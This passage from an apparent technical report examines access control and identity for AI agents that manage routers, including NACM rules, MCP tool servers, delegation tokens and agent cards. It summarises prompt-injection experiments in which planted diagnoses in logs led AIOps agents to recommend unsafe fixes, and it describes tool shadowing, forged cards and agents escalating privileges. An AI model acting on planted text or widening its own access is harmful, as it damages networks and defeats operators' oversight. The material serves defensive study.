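Bierman and Bjorklund require no permission for changes that are side effects of a permitted change. In the access-list model, for example, an entry can have UDP conditions or TCP conditions but not both, so a router that adds a TCP condition removes the UDP ones. An agent that may create conditions but not delete them could therefore delete the UDP conditions of an existing filter by adding a TCP one.

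Drafts are another weak point. When a user commits a candidate configuration, the router checks whether that user, rather than whoever wrote the draft, has permission to change the affected data. If several sessions share one candidate, an engineer who commits an unrelated change could also commit the agent's filter while it is still awaiting approval. The filter would then take effect under the engineer's name.

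A router sends a notification when an event occurs, and NACM can only allow or block the whole message. If a notification about a failed login includes the username that the caller typed, the administrator has to block the notification or let a stranger's text through. In the example above, `deny-rest` would not block it, because rules for data don't apply to notifications outside the data tree. The router would send it under the permissive read default.

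When the router leaves out data that the user isn't allowed to read, it doesn't indicate that anything is missing. A diagnosis agent could conclude that no filter exists when it just can't see the filter. Smith and Pai's program relies on a backup of the target's state, but under narrow read permissions an incomplete backup can look successful too.

### Router or NMS

The router can apply the five rules only if the session uses the username `filter-agent-7`. If the NMS opens the session under its own account, the router receives the NMS's username no matter who made the request. That account needs enough permissions for every agent and engineer who works through the NMS, so the router would let the filtering agent attach its list to any interface. A tool server that uses one shared login creates the same problem.

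Adding the agent's name to a NETCONF request doesn't change what the router permits, because the router bases permissions on the session's username. NETCONF lets a client add extra attributes to a request, such as the `user-id` in an example from Enns and colleagues, and the router copies them into its reply. This can help the NMS match its log entries to the router's replies.

The NMS may even have an account to which no rules apply. YumaWorks, which develops NETCONF software for network devices, says in *Access Control* that its software exempts any configured superuser from NACM, even when enforcement is on. YumaWorks advises against using such an account in normal operation. If an NMS logged in as a superuser, even perfect rules on the router would not restrict the agents behind it.

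An NMS that uses its own account must authenticate each agent and check the request against that agent's rules before it contacts the router. Cui and colleagues place the access check earlier, within the agent system, and Ma and colleagues would enforce policy in the environment where the agents run. Both arrangements stop ordinary mistakes, but an attacker who took over the agents' environment could send requests straight to the NMS, so the NMS should check requests again. *Network Management Agent Concept* (Zhao, 2026) describes the relationship between management agents and existing network controllers as still unclear, so network companies can't yet rely on an agreed division of this work.

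The router can still provide a second check if the NMS uses a separate router account for requests from each kind of agent. The filtering account could edit only `agent-flood`, and the diagnosis account could only read. If a fault in the NMS let through a request to attach the list to another interface, the router would still reject it. All filtering agents would share one account, so the router couldn't distinguish between them and the NMS would have to record which one acted.

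That record also helps to detect attacks. A router that uses NACM counts the writes it has denied since its last restart, and a sudden increase could mean that planted text was causing an agent to attempt writes beyond its permissions. But the standard defines only one total for all users, so the NMS needs its own log to identify the agent and the text it had just read.

### Command lines and gNMI

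NACM applies to NETCONF and to RESTCONF, a related protocol that runs over HTTPS. Many routers also accept typed commands, and often a central server must approve each one through the TACACS+ protocol. This server receives the command's arguments, so unlike NACM it can refuse a filter because of its destination. However, it has to match the command's text, which differs between manufacturers. On many routers, an engineer selects an access list with one command and then types its entries on separate lines. A server that checks each line separately may receive a new entry's destination but not which list the entry belongs to.

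The third common route is gNMI, a protocol from OpenConfig, a group of network companies that develops shared management standards. Like NACM, OpenConfig's path-based authorisation uses rules that give users or groups read or write access to parts of a data tree. It applies the most specific matching rule rather than the first, and denies access if none matches. It therefore avoids NACM's permissive read default and its dependence on rule order. But it doesn't check values either, so it would also permit the /24 filter for an agent with write access to the list.

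A router that supports several of these routes needs consistent access rules for all of them. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Extensions for Network Equipment Management* (Zeng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proposes turning the router into a tool server. The draft, which expired in May 2026, offers an agent separate tools for YANG data, typed commands and configuration files. It requires role-based access control for configuration commands but doesn't connect those roles to NACM groups. An agent with the five rules above might therefore fail to attach its list through the YANG tool, then succeed by typing the equivalent command. When a router denies access, the draft's suggested remedies include "Escalate role", which an agent might treat as the next step in its task, while a person could judge whether it is appropriate.

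One way to avoid this is to give the agent fewer choices. Ma and Wu (*Rethinking YANG-based Service and Network Management in the Era of Agentic AI*, 2026) suggest that agents call tools with a few structured parameters instead of writing YANG data themselves. They expect this to reduce invalid configurations. It can also limit an agent's authority. A tool that accepts one destination address and always adds /32 can't produce the /24 filter. This works only if the agent has no other way to edit the list. Ma and Wu also call for lists of blocked commands, which are weaker because an agent can still use any harmful command the administrator didn't block.

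### Permissions for a single task

The filtering agent needs write access only during a flood. A NACM rule has no expiry time, so other software must withdraw the permission. If an administrator changes the rules on the router, the withdrawal takes effect quickly, because the router applies the rules in force when it starts to process each message. Changing the agent's groups on a central login server may take longer, because the router learns those groups when the session opens, and NETCONF sessions can be long.

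Removing the agent from its group can expand its read access. If `filter-agent-7` belongs only to `filter-agents`, removing it takes away its write access, but `hide-descriptions` and `deny-rest` also stop applying to it. The permissive read default then lets it read nearly everything. The administrator should instead move the agent to a read-only group or set the read default to deny.

Changing the rules on many routers for each task also creates a new risk, because some program must have permission to edit them. An attacker who controlled that program could give any agent any access. Bierman and Bjorklund also warn that editing the rules directly in the running configuration can briefly allow unintended access. It is safer to leave stable, fairly narrow rules on the routers and to manage temporary permissions on the NMS. For the flood, the NMS might record this permission:

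- **Agent and task:** `filter-agent-7`, for the flood against 203.0.113.7
- **Routers:** the three edge routers where the flood enters
- **Change:** one new entry in `agent-flood`, with the destination 203.0.113.7/32
- **Time:** 30 minutes

This permission excludes the /24 filter because the NMS can check values as well as paths. It also limits the agent's access to edge routers in three cities for the duration of this flood. Conventional software or an operator should choose the routers and the destination. If the agent filled in these fields from logs, an attacker could plant text in the logs to widen the agent's permission.

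The filter will still be on the routers when the 30 minutes are over, so there must be a way to remove it. The NMS could let the agent delete its own entry after its permission to create one expires, or the NMS could delete the entry at a set time. NACM controls create and delete access separately, so the rules on the router can support either choice.

### Separate accounts for reading and writing

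A company can also split an agent's work between two accounts. The part that reads telemetry and logs uses an account without write access, and a separate program uses a second account to submit filters that have passed the checks. Planted text in a log could then make the model propose a bad filter but couldn't make it write to the router directly. This applies the privilege-dropping rule that David C cites.

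The separation fails if the model can call the writing program without restriction, because the model would then effectively have the second account's authority. The program must accept only proposals in a fixed form and run its checks on every one.

The writing account doesn't need broad read access, but even without it, the account can still learn something about data it isn't allowed to read. Bierman and Bjorklund describe "fishing" attacks, in which a user repeatedly tries edits and learns from the error messages whether hidden data exist. Limiting failed requests would slow these attacks.

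### Agents created at run time

NACM is poorly suited to agents created during an incident. Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues argue the same of existing access systems in general. *Campus Agent Identification and Scope-Down Access Control* (Shang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mismatch in campus networks, where agents call several tools in succession, often without continuous supervision.

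Certificates partly resolve this objection. With a certification authority for agents, a router can recognise a newly created agent. NACM paths can also include the current user's name, so a single rule can let each agent write to the access list that has its name. But Badra and colleagues define how a router derives a username, not a group, and a new agent without a group gets only the default permissions.

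Each way of telling a router which group an agent belongs to has a drawback. Over SSH, a central login service can report the group, but an attacker who can tamper with the exchange between that service and the router might add the agent to a more powerful group. The router can give the same username to every agent with a certificate from the authority, but then it can't tell them apart. The NMS can add each new agent to a group on every router the agent needs, but this requires a program with permission to edit the access rules. If the NMS manages permissions for each task, it can create them when it creates the agent, without changing the routers' rules.

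Ma and colleagues raise the broader objection that static limits assume someone can predict every way an agent might fail. This is a fair criticism of block lists, but not of NACM's default for writes. Under that default, the router refuses every write that no rule permits, so the administrator doesn't have to foresee the agent attaching its list to the wrong interface. The objection applies more strongly to the configuration the agent may edit, where the router accepts both the /24 filter and the correct one. An NMS that checks every request can also tighten an agent's limits between requests, as Ma and colleagues require.

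A software update can also add new data and operations to a router, and Bierman and Bjorklund advise administrators to make sure that the rules still fit. By default, every user can read most of the new data and execute most of the new operations, even if nobody has decided that they should. If the rules for agents end by denying all reading and execution that earlier rules don't permit, an agent that needs a new operation will fail until an administrator permits it. The failure delays the agent's work, but it brings the new operation to the administrator's attention before an agent can use it.

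## Identity and delegated authority across tools and agents

A router applies its access rules to the username that opened the session, but a request may pass through several programs before one of them logs in. For example, an operator instructs a coordinating agent, which assigns a task agent to filter a traffic flood. The task agent calls a tool server, which logs in to the router. At each step, a program can pass on the requester's identity or substitute its own.

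MCP connects agents to tool servers, and A2A connects agents to each other. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that A2A is moving to the Agentic AI Foundation, which already hosts MCP.

### An MCP exchange step by step

The latest version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026 and was still current in September, according to WorkOS (2026), which sells login software. Suppose the filtering agent wants to block the flood against 203.0.113.7 with a tool named `drop_udp_flood`. The program that runs the agent contains an MCP client, which handles the exchange:

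1. Discovery: the client asks the server for its list of tools. The server may return a shorter list to a caller with fewer permissions.
2. Description: each tool in the list has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that defines its inputs. The client passes these to the model, which uses them to choose a tool.
3. Authorisation: if the server requires an access token, the client obtains one. A server that protects its tool list too refuses the first request until the client has a token.
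4. Call: the client sends the tool's name and the arguments that the model has chosen.
5. Result: the server runs the tool and returns text or structured data, along with a marker that shows whether the tool failed. The client adds the result to the model's input.

Earlier versions began with a handshake that opened a session. As Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains, every request now carries its own protocol version and list of client capabilities. Apart from those details, the agent's call might look like this:

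```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer (access token)
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: drop_udp_flood

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "drop_udp_flood",
   "arguments": {"router": "edge-1",
                 "source": "198.51.100.0/24",
                 "host": "203.0.113.7",
                 "approval_id": "A-118"}}}
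```

Model Context Protocol (2026) now requires each tool call to carry the tool's name in a header so that a gateway, a program between client and server, can authorise the call without reading its body. A developer can also have the client copy an argument such as `host` into a header, which would let the gateway refuse, for example, any destination except 203.0.113.7. The gateway relies on the server to reject a call whose body differs from its headers, and the protocol defines an error for this.

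The tool server's text enters the model's input at steps 2 and 5, so anyone who can edit a tool's description can put an instruction into that input without touching the telemetry. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate inputs, control access, rate-limit calls and clean their output. But it only recommends that clients check results, log calls and ask a person to confirm sensitive operations. A client can therefore comply with the protocol even if it applies every filter without asking anyone.

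### Tokens for one server

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specifies that tokens come from an authorisation server, which can be the company's existing login service. When a client sends a request without a token, the tool server refuses it and returns the address of a document that names the authorisation server. The client asks that server for a token, giving the tool server's web address in the `resource` field. In the standard procedure, a user then approves the request in a browser. The client attaches the resulting token to every call.

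The tool server must check that the token names it as the intended recipient. If the company that runs an external simulation tool keeps a copy of the agent's token for that tool, it can't use the token to install a filter, because the filter server would reject it. This protection depends on the authorisation server supporting the `resource` field. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to send the field even to servers that don't support it. A stolen token for the filter server itself would still work there until it expires, so the document recommends short-lived tokens.

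Authorisation is optional in MCP. A tool server that runs as a local program on the agent's machine normally skips it and takes its credentials from the machine's settings. If several agents use that machine, they may all share the same login.

When a token doesn't cover a call, the server's refusal should list the missing permissions. A client that acts for a user should then request a token that includes them. If planted text leads the diagnosis agent, which should only read, to call the filter tool, its client would automatically request write permission, and the authorisation server or the user would have to refuse. A client that acts on its own behalf may abandon the call instead of requesting more permissions, which is safer for an agent that has no reason to write.

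MCP also forbids a tool server from forwarding the client's token to another system. The tool server needs a separate token or login to reach the NMS or a router. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that a forwarded token can bypass checks and make a request appear in the receiving system's logs under the wrong identity. But the ban can leave a gap in the audit trail, because the agent's identity doesn't reach the router unless the tool server's own login passes it on.

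### Where the tool server sits

*Applicability of MCP for the Network Management*, a 2026 Internet-Draft by Yang, Wu and colleagues at Huawei, Telefonica, Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Nokia, describes several places where the tool server could be located. The draft is valid until 7 January 2027.

The controller, the central software that configures many devices, can offer its functions as tools, for example to another company's agents. As with requests that go through the NMS, the router then receives only the controller's username unless the controller opens a separate session for each caller.

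A standalone tool server can instead run a company's existing automation scripts when an agent calls them. This suits older routers because their software doesn't have to change. However, the server needs a login for every router it manages, and an attacker who took over the server could use all of those logins.

If the tool server runs on the router, the router can check the agent's token and log the agent's identity. Yang and colleagues warn that network devices have limited processing power and memory, so a tool server could interfere with their normal operation. They also describe a variant in which an agent on one router calls tools on another. In that setup, a compromised router could send requests to its neighbours, so each router would need rules for other routers as well as for agents and engineers.

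Outside suppliers can run tool servers too, as with the simulation tool, and these servers don't need a login on the company's routers.

### The confused deputy in a batch configuration tool

An appendix to the draft by Yang and colleagues contains code for a tool that configures many devices at once. It is an illustration, not a product, and elsewhere the draft calls for strict access controls and for users to verify each operation. But it is a useful example because a company that turns old scripts into tools could easily repeat its flaws. A simplified version looks like this:

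```python
def batch_configure(device_ips, commands, credential_id):
    results = {}
    for ip in device_ips:
        username, password = stored_logins[ip]
        router = log_in(ip, username, password)
        results[ip] = router.send(commands)
    return {"success": True, "details": results}
```

The stored logins shown in the draft are for an account named `admin`, and the password is hardcoded. The function receives a credential identifier but never uses it.

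Suppose the router's rules let the diagnosis agent read but not write, and the agent can also call a tool whose server logs in to the router as `admin`. A stranger tries to log in to the router with a username that reads like an instruction to delete the access list `agent-flood`. The agent finds this text in the log and calls the tool with the matching command. The router deletes the list because `admin` has permission to do so.

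In this attack, the tool server is the confused deputy. The stranger has no authority over the router, and the diagnosis agent has no write permission, but the tool server uses the administrator's authority on behalf of both. Nobody has stolen a password, and the router has enforced its rules correctly.

| Flaw | Controls it weakens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The tool accepts any command as text. | Authorisation, validation | The schema checks only that the commands are text. Permission to use the tool becomes permission to do anything the stored account can do. |
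| The tool logs in with a stored administrator password. | Authentication, authorisation, audit | The router can't recognise the agent, so it applies the administrator's rules and records `admin`. |
| The tool ignores the credential identifier. | Authentication, authorisation, audit | A caller that names a read-only credential still gets the administrator's. A log of the call's arguments would name a credential that the tool never used. |
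| The tool reports success whatever the router answered. | Validation, audit | The agent may tell the operator that a filter is in place when the router has rejected it. |

The tool has no field for an approval, which weakens integrity protection. Even over an encrypted connection, it can't detect whether someone changed the commands after the operator approved them. The draft's sample data contain this kind of discrepancy, since the request applies a routing protocol to a range of 65,536 addresses while the commands in the sample replies cover only 256. The sample request also misspells the `commands` field as `command`, so a server that checked its inputs would reject it.

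The code also has no step to undo the loop's changes, so if the tool can't log in to the third router on the list, the first two keep the new configuration.

MCP's security guidance uses "confused deputy" for a narrower problem, in which a tool server connects many clients to an outside service under one fixed identity. If the user's browser has stored a record of an earlier consent, an attacker can use a crafted link to gain access without a new consent screen. The remedy is to ask the user for consent for each client. That would not fix the batch tool, because it would still use an administrator account for every caller.

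### A narrower tool

A safer tool would do one job and log in to the router under the caller's own account. This schema defines the inputs of `drop_udp_flood`:

```json
{
  "name": "drop_udp_flood",
  "description": "Drop UDP traffic from one address block to one host",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "router": {"enum": ["edge-1", "edge-2", "edge-3"]},
      "source": {"type": "string"},
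      "host": {"type": "string", "format": "ipv4"},
      "approval_id": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["router", "source", "host", "approval_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The schema has no field for commands, so the model can't request anything except this kind of filter. The code behind it, with the details of each check left out, could be:

```python
def drop_udp_flood(caller, router, source, host, approval_id):
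    source = IPv4Network(source)
    host = IPv4Address(host)            # one address, never a block
    if source.prefixlen < 24:
        raise ValueError("source block is too large")

    change = make_filter(router, "agent-flood", source, host)
    check_permission(caller, change)
    use_approval(approval_id, caller, change)   # works only once

    log_attempt(caller, approval_id, change)
    with netconf_login(router, account_for(caller)) as session:
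        answer = session.add_entry(change)
        applied = answer.ok and session.has_entry(change)
    log_answer(caller, change, answer)

    return {"applied": applied, "error": answer.error_code}
```

The server takes `caller` from the verified token, so the model can't choose it. For `filter-agent-7`, the server opens a NETCONF session under that name, and the router applies the agent's own access rules. If the diagnosis agent called this tool, `check_permission` would refuse the request. If `check_permission` mistakenly allowed it, the router would still refuse it, because the diagnosis agent's account can't write.

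The NMS issues the approval identifier after an operator approves a particular filter, and `use_approval` rejects any call that doesn't match that filter. MCP also lets a server ask for confirmation during a call, but the client supplies the answer. The approval here comes from the NMS because a faulty client could otherwise confirm its own request.

Yang and colleagues warn that a slow operation can look like a failure and lead a user to send it again. Here a second attempt would fail because the approval works only once, so the agent would have to read the router's list to find out what happened. The log would also contain an attempt without an answer.

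The tool server holds the logins of every agent that uses it, so an attacker who controlled the server could act as any of those agents. The final check confirms only that the entry is in the list, so an earlier entry could still let the flood through. A filter can also specify one valid host but the wrong one, so the permission check needs a record of which customer is under attack.

### What tool metadata can and can't do

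Yang and colleagues propose attaching metadata to every network management tool. The metadata describes the operation's type, scope and risk level, the protocols it supports, and whether the tool can undo it. It also states conditions, such as the authorisation a call needs, whether a person must approve it and how fresh the tool's data are.

An agent can use this information for planning. If the entry for `drop_udp_flood` shows that a person must approve each call, the agent can prepare the evidence and request approval first. But the entry doesn't make the tool server wait for approval, so a misled agent can call the tool without it. Yang and colleagues leave enforcement to separate software that applies the company's policy before the operation runs.

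MCP already has a few such labels, called annotations. They indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes could be destructive, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool interacts with outside parties. If a tool has no annotations, clients should assume the riskier case for each. In a March blog post, the MCP maintainers describe annotations as hints, because an untrustworthy server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clients must therefore treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

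Even an honest risk label can mislead when a tool can make very different kinds of changes. The batch tool can rename an interface or delete every filter, so no single risk level describes it. `drop_udp_flood` always makes the same kind of change, so its risk level is useful to the operator.

A tool's risk also depends on which other tools the agent has. The blog post cites Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A network agent could easily have all three, because it can read router configurations, read a stranger's text in a log and send a request to an external simulation tool. Each tool might be rated low risk on its own, but a sentence planted in the log could lead the agent to send the configurations to the simulation tool. To prevent this, a gateway could block external calls once the agent has read untrusted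 text. The gateway should enforce this rule itself, using labels that the network company has written or checked.

### Tool registries

If a company has many tool servers, an agent needs a way to find the right one. Yang and colleagues propose a repository in which each server registers its identifier, capabilities and tools. An agent asks the repository for a capability, such as editing access lists, and receives a server's address. It then obtains authorisation from that server and calls the tool.

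This procedure includes authorisation between agent and server but does not check who may register. If an attacker registered a server described as able to edit access lists, the repository could send the filtering agent to it. The agent's token would correctly name the attacker's server as its recipient, because the agent asked to use that server.

A tool's name doesn't reliably identify the server that provides it, because names need to be unique only within one server. The MCP specification also warns clients not to rely on the name a server gives itself. Yang and colleagues describe "tool shadowing", in which a malicious server copies the name of a legitimate tool to intercept its calls. The client should therefore combine each tool's name with an identifier that the company has assigned to the server.

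The draft also warns about "rug pulls", in which an attacker changes a tool's definition after installation. Yet its registration procedure passes on changes automatically when someone adds or removes a tool. A network company could instead store a cryptographic hash of each definition it has approved and refuse any tool whose hash has changed. This check would detect a new description or input field but not new code behind an unchanged definition, so the company also has to control who can update the server.

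### Agent Cards and their signatures

In *Applicability of A2A to the Network Management* (Lopez, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), an agent at the level of customer services keeps a registry of the network and task agents below it. Each network agent keeps a registry of its task agents and of the agents on routers. A coordinating agent uses the Agent Cards in a registry to choose which agent does each part of a job.

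A client reads an Agent Card before it has any other reason to trust the agent. *Card Signing*, from the documentation of the AG2 agent framework, explains that a forged card could redirect requests to another host, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks. A2A 1.0 therefore allows the publisher to sign the card. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client verifies the signature by first putting the card's fields into a standard order and removing unnecessary spaces, so that the same card always produces the same text. It then looks up the publisher's key and checks the signature against this text.

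Signatures on agent cards are optional, and AG2's framework leaves signing and verification off unless a developer enables them. If a client accepts unsigned cards, an attacker could remove the signature. A valid signature isn't enough either, because an attacker can sign a forged card with a key they created. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* recommends a policy that defines which signers the client accepts, where it gets their keys and what happens when someone revokes a key or a card.

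A signed card identifies its publisher, but not who started a task. Lopez and colleagues give a sample message in which a network agent asks a task agent to diagnose a fault. The message's role field contains the value for a user, although the sender is an agent acting on an operator's request, and the message doesn't identify the operator. If a task agent's developer treated every message with this role as a human instruction, other agents would gain the operator's authority by default.

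The same sample includes the request in ordinary language and the fault details as structured data based on a YANG model. Lopez and colleagues expect the structure to remove ambiguity, and it does let software check types and required fields. But the receiving agent still needs a rule for when the text and the data disagree, for example if they refer to different services.

Lopez and colleagues also propose a sequence in which one agent writes a configuration, a second validates it and a third sends it to the devices. Each agent receives only the previous agent's output. This limits how much text reaches the last agent, but it also means that agent never receives the operator's original request. If the second agent passed on a filter for 203.0.113.0/24, the third would have no way to detect that the operator had asked to protect only one address.

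### A2A-T, the telecom variant

A2A-T adds telecom-specific structure to A2A without changing the underlying protocol. TM Forum's *Autonomy fails without trust* describes three extensions. Task-T gives each task a fixed structure, Event-T lets agents subscribe to events in other parts of the network, and Negotiation-T lets agents agree on the goal and whether it is feasible before they begin. LF Networking, the networking branch of the Linux Foundation, hosts open-source software for A2A-T. The software includes a registry that handles agents' authentication, addresses and skills, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei to Open Source A2A-T Agent-to-Agent Protocol at MWC 2026*.

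A project that TM Forum showed in June 2026 adds a gateway that permits only approved kinds of communication and guards against free-text commands. TM Forum expects the structured messages to reduce exposure to prompt injection but does not report testing this against attacks. The gateway could block an injected free-text instruction, but it would need a separate check on values to block a correctly formatted task with the wrong address.

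In this project, operators approve written procedures in advance, and the agents carry them out without asking for approval of each action. An audit log that nobody can alter records which agent acted in each exchange between suppliers' agents. For the flood, the log could show that `filter-agent-7` submitted the filter, but an investigator would also want to know whose authority it used.

### From the operator to the device log

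Suppose the operator logs in to the NMS as `operator-12` and tells `coordinator-2` to stop the flood. The request then passes through these steps:

1. `coordinator-2` finds the filtering agent in the registry, checks its Agent Card and sends it the task. Its token identifies `coordinator-2`.
2. `filter-agent-7` calls `drop_udp_flood`. Its token identifies `filter-agent-7` and names the tool server as recipient.
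3. The tool server checks the token and the approval, then logs in to the router.
4. The router records the username of that session.

The operator's identity is lost at the first step unless the coordinating agent includes it in the task. If the coordinating agent just writes "requested by operator-12" in a message, the filtering agent has no proof that the operator made the request, since planted text could contain the same words.

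A delegation token would provide that proof. It is a signed credential that names both the person who granted the authority and the agent now using it. OAuth has a standard for this, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693). When `filter-agent-7` calls the tool server, the main contents of its token could be:

```json
{
  "sub": "operator-12",
  "act": {
    "sub": "filter-agent-7",
    "act": {"sub": "coordinator-2"}
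  },
  "aud": "https://filters.example.net/mcp",
  "scope": "filter:add"
}
```

The first `sub` field names the operator. The outer `act` field names the current agent, and the inner one names the agent that acted before it. Under the standard, the tool server may base its decision on the operator and the current agent, but it must treat earlier agents as information only. The authorisation server therefore has to limit the permissions each time it issues a new token in the chain. For example, the operator may have permission to edit any router, but the token for `filter-agent-7` should permit only one kind of filter.

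The MCP rules for tying tokens to a server don't require a token to name everyone in the chain. When Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation, it listed delegated authority and trustworthy agent identity among the topics for further standards. Companies that want tokens naming everyone in the chain therefore have to choose how to combine existing standards, and every agent and tool server in the chain must support that combination.

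The router is often the weakest link, because NETCONF over SSH or TLS provides a username and not a delegation token. The table shows what the router's log would contain in each case:

| Arrangement | Identity in the router's log | Whose rules the router applies | Where to find the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared account | `admin` | the administrator's | in the records of the tool server, the agents and the NMS, if they can be matched |
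| Account per agent | `filter-agent-7` | the filtering agent's | in the records of the agents and the NMS |
| Delegated token, checked by a separate tool server | the account the tool server uses, such as `admin` or `filter-agent-7` | that account's | in the tool server's record of the token |
| Delegated token, checked by a tool server on the router | `filter-agent-7`, acting for `operator-12` | the agent's, within limits set by the operator's permissions | in the router's log |

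The last row assumes that the router's software records both names and connects the token to its access rules. For most existing routers, the practical choice is to give each agent its own account and record the delegation token in the tool server's log. Including a task identifier in both the router's log and the tool server's log would help an investigator match the entries.

Even a complete chain doesn't show that the operator wanted the filter. If a planted log line misleads the agent after the operator has started the task, the token still names `operator-12`. An investigator who looked only at the token might blame the operator for a filter the operator had never seen. The log should therefore record who started the task separately from who approved the exact change.

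Sometimes no person starts the task. If rising counters trigger the filtering agent at night, the token should identify the automatic rule that started the task. Using the identity of the engineer on duty would give the agent that engineer's permissions and leave a false record of who made the request.

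## Experiments with false content in telemetry and retrieval stores

An agent may base a filter on text that a stranger typed at a login prompt, even when a delegation token proves who started the task. Researchers have tested how agents behave after reading such text, but mostly with cloud services and office software, so their results are indirect evidence for network management.

### How outsiders write part of the telemetry

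Software records an error together with the input that caused it so that engineers can diagnose the problem. If someone requests a web page that doesn't exist, the log usually contains the requested address and often the browser name sent with the request. Anyone who can reach the service can therefore write text into its logs without breaking in.

Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, sort log fields by who chose the value. The cloud provider sets some fields, such as the credential and network address behind a request. The caller supplies others, such as file names and browser identifiers, which the provider records word for word. Manivannan and Alharthi want software to shorten, escape and clearly mark the caller's fields before a model reads them, and never to link events using the raw values. Their prototype follows only the rule about linking events.

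On an edge router, packet counters and timestamps come from the device, while attempted usernames come from whoever is trying to log in. Other equipment records more outside text. For example, a customer's device can set the host name it announces when it joins a network. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) notes that earlier machine learning in mobile networks took a fixed set of numbers as input, while an LLM agent also reads text from logs, suppliers' interfaces and users' devices. The paper warns that an injection at the edge could spread to the rest of the network through a shared tool protocol, but doesn't test this.

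An attacker can also mislead an agent through numeric telemetry, without planting text in any log, because the sender of a UDP packet can forge its source address. An attacker could make the flood against 203.0.113.7 appear to come from 198.51.100.0/24, and an agent that blocked this range would cut off legitimate users in that range from the server, even though every counter was correct. The main experiments on telemetry concern text, so they don't measure this risk.

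### An attack through error messages

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, carried out the most detailed study of planted telemetry. AIOps is the use of AI in IT operations, such as finding out why an online service has failed. The attacker in the study has no account on the target system and doesn't know which agent or model it uses. An automated program does the work:

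1. It scans the public service to identify its software and lists the pages and functions that accept input.
2. It sends faulty requests with the planted text in every field it can safely change, and requests pages that don't exist.
3. The service logs the errors, including the planted text, and the number of errors sets off an alert.
4. The alert starts the agent, which reads the logs to find the cause.
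5. The agent recommends or applies the remedy that the planted text suggests.

The text gives a plausible cause for the errors and a remedy that would make the system less secure, but it contains no commands to the agent. The attacker also produces the errors, so they can write an explanation that fits the problem the agent has to solve.

In one run, the text attributed the errors to an incompatibility in the web server, and the agent recommended installing software from a source the attacker controlled. The agent also looked up the server's exact version and added it to the diagnosis. This correct detail would make the false diagnosis more convincing to a human reviewer.

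Pasquini and colleagues used three test applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. They ran two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, each with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The agents could read logs, measurements and records of requests, run shell commands and submit a solution. The attacker had one of three goals: to add a malicious software source, to downgrade a program to a vulnerable version, or to weaken a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The applications had no real fault in any of the 180 trials.

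The attack succeeded in 90% of trials. A trial counted as a success if another language model judged that the agent's remedy matched the attacker's goal. The researchers checked 20 of these judgements by hand and found no mistakes.

| What varied | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Application | social network 97%, shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
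| Attacker's goal | downgrade 93%, software source 88%, security setting 88% |

The hotel service was the hardest target because it recorded only request URLs, and URL encoding garbled the planted text. The shop produced a large amount of telemetry that outsiders couldn't influence, so the agent sometimes never read a planted entry.

The attack also worked when the agent inspected the system on a schedule rather than in response to an alert. It succeeded in 11 of 15 trials, even with the combination of agent and model that had resisted best.

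The researchers also tried ten standard prompt injections, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, on the easiest target. None of these obvious commands succeeded, although the agents had accepted a convincing diagnosis. In just over half of the trials, the agent recognised the injected text as malicious.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2, both commercial injection filters, missed every planted diagnosis, and DataSentinel, an academic filter, caught 15%. None of them raised a false alarm on clean text. They did badly because they are trained to find attempts to take over a model, and a log line that gives the wrong cause for an error contains little for them to detect.

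The 90% figure doesn't apply directly to routers. The study tested IT operations with models from 2024 and 2025 and, except in the filter tests, assumed the defender was unaware of the attack. Network companies normally block logins to their routers from the public internet, so an outsider has fewer fields to write in. The hotel service may be the closest comparison because it also gave the attacker only one narrow channel. The attack still worked in 82% of trials there.

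The agents in the study could also run any shell command. An agent that can change the network only through `drop_udp_flood` can't install software, whatever it reads in a log. An attacker would have to find a harmful action that the tool allows, such as filtering the wrong block of source addresses.

### Tests on newer models

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) is the closest test on newer models. Shah, an independent researcher, planted commands in cloud logs and error reports. Eight models acted as debugging assistants, and the test software intercepted the commands they issued before they could run. Each model was given 32 attacks and ten harmless logs, five times each.

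The table gives the share of attack trials in which the model's first dangerous command was the planted one. In the middle column, the assistant's instructions allowed it to investigate and fix problems. In the last column, its instructions were to report its findings without applying any fix.

| Model | Allowed to fix problems | Told only to report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
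| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

The choice of model matters, but the same model can follow an attacker at different rates in different tests. GPT-4o did so in 96% of trials in the study by Pasquini and colleagues and in 52.5% in Shah's test, which used different planted text and a different agent. Wording also made a large difference within Shah's test. GPT-4o resisted a log entry with an obvious override in all five trials but obeyed an entry that cited an invented procedure number in all five.

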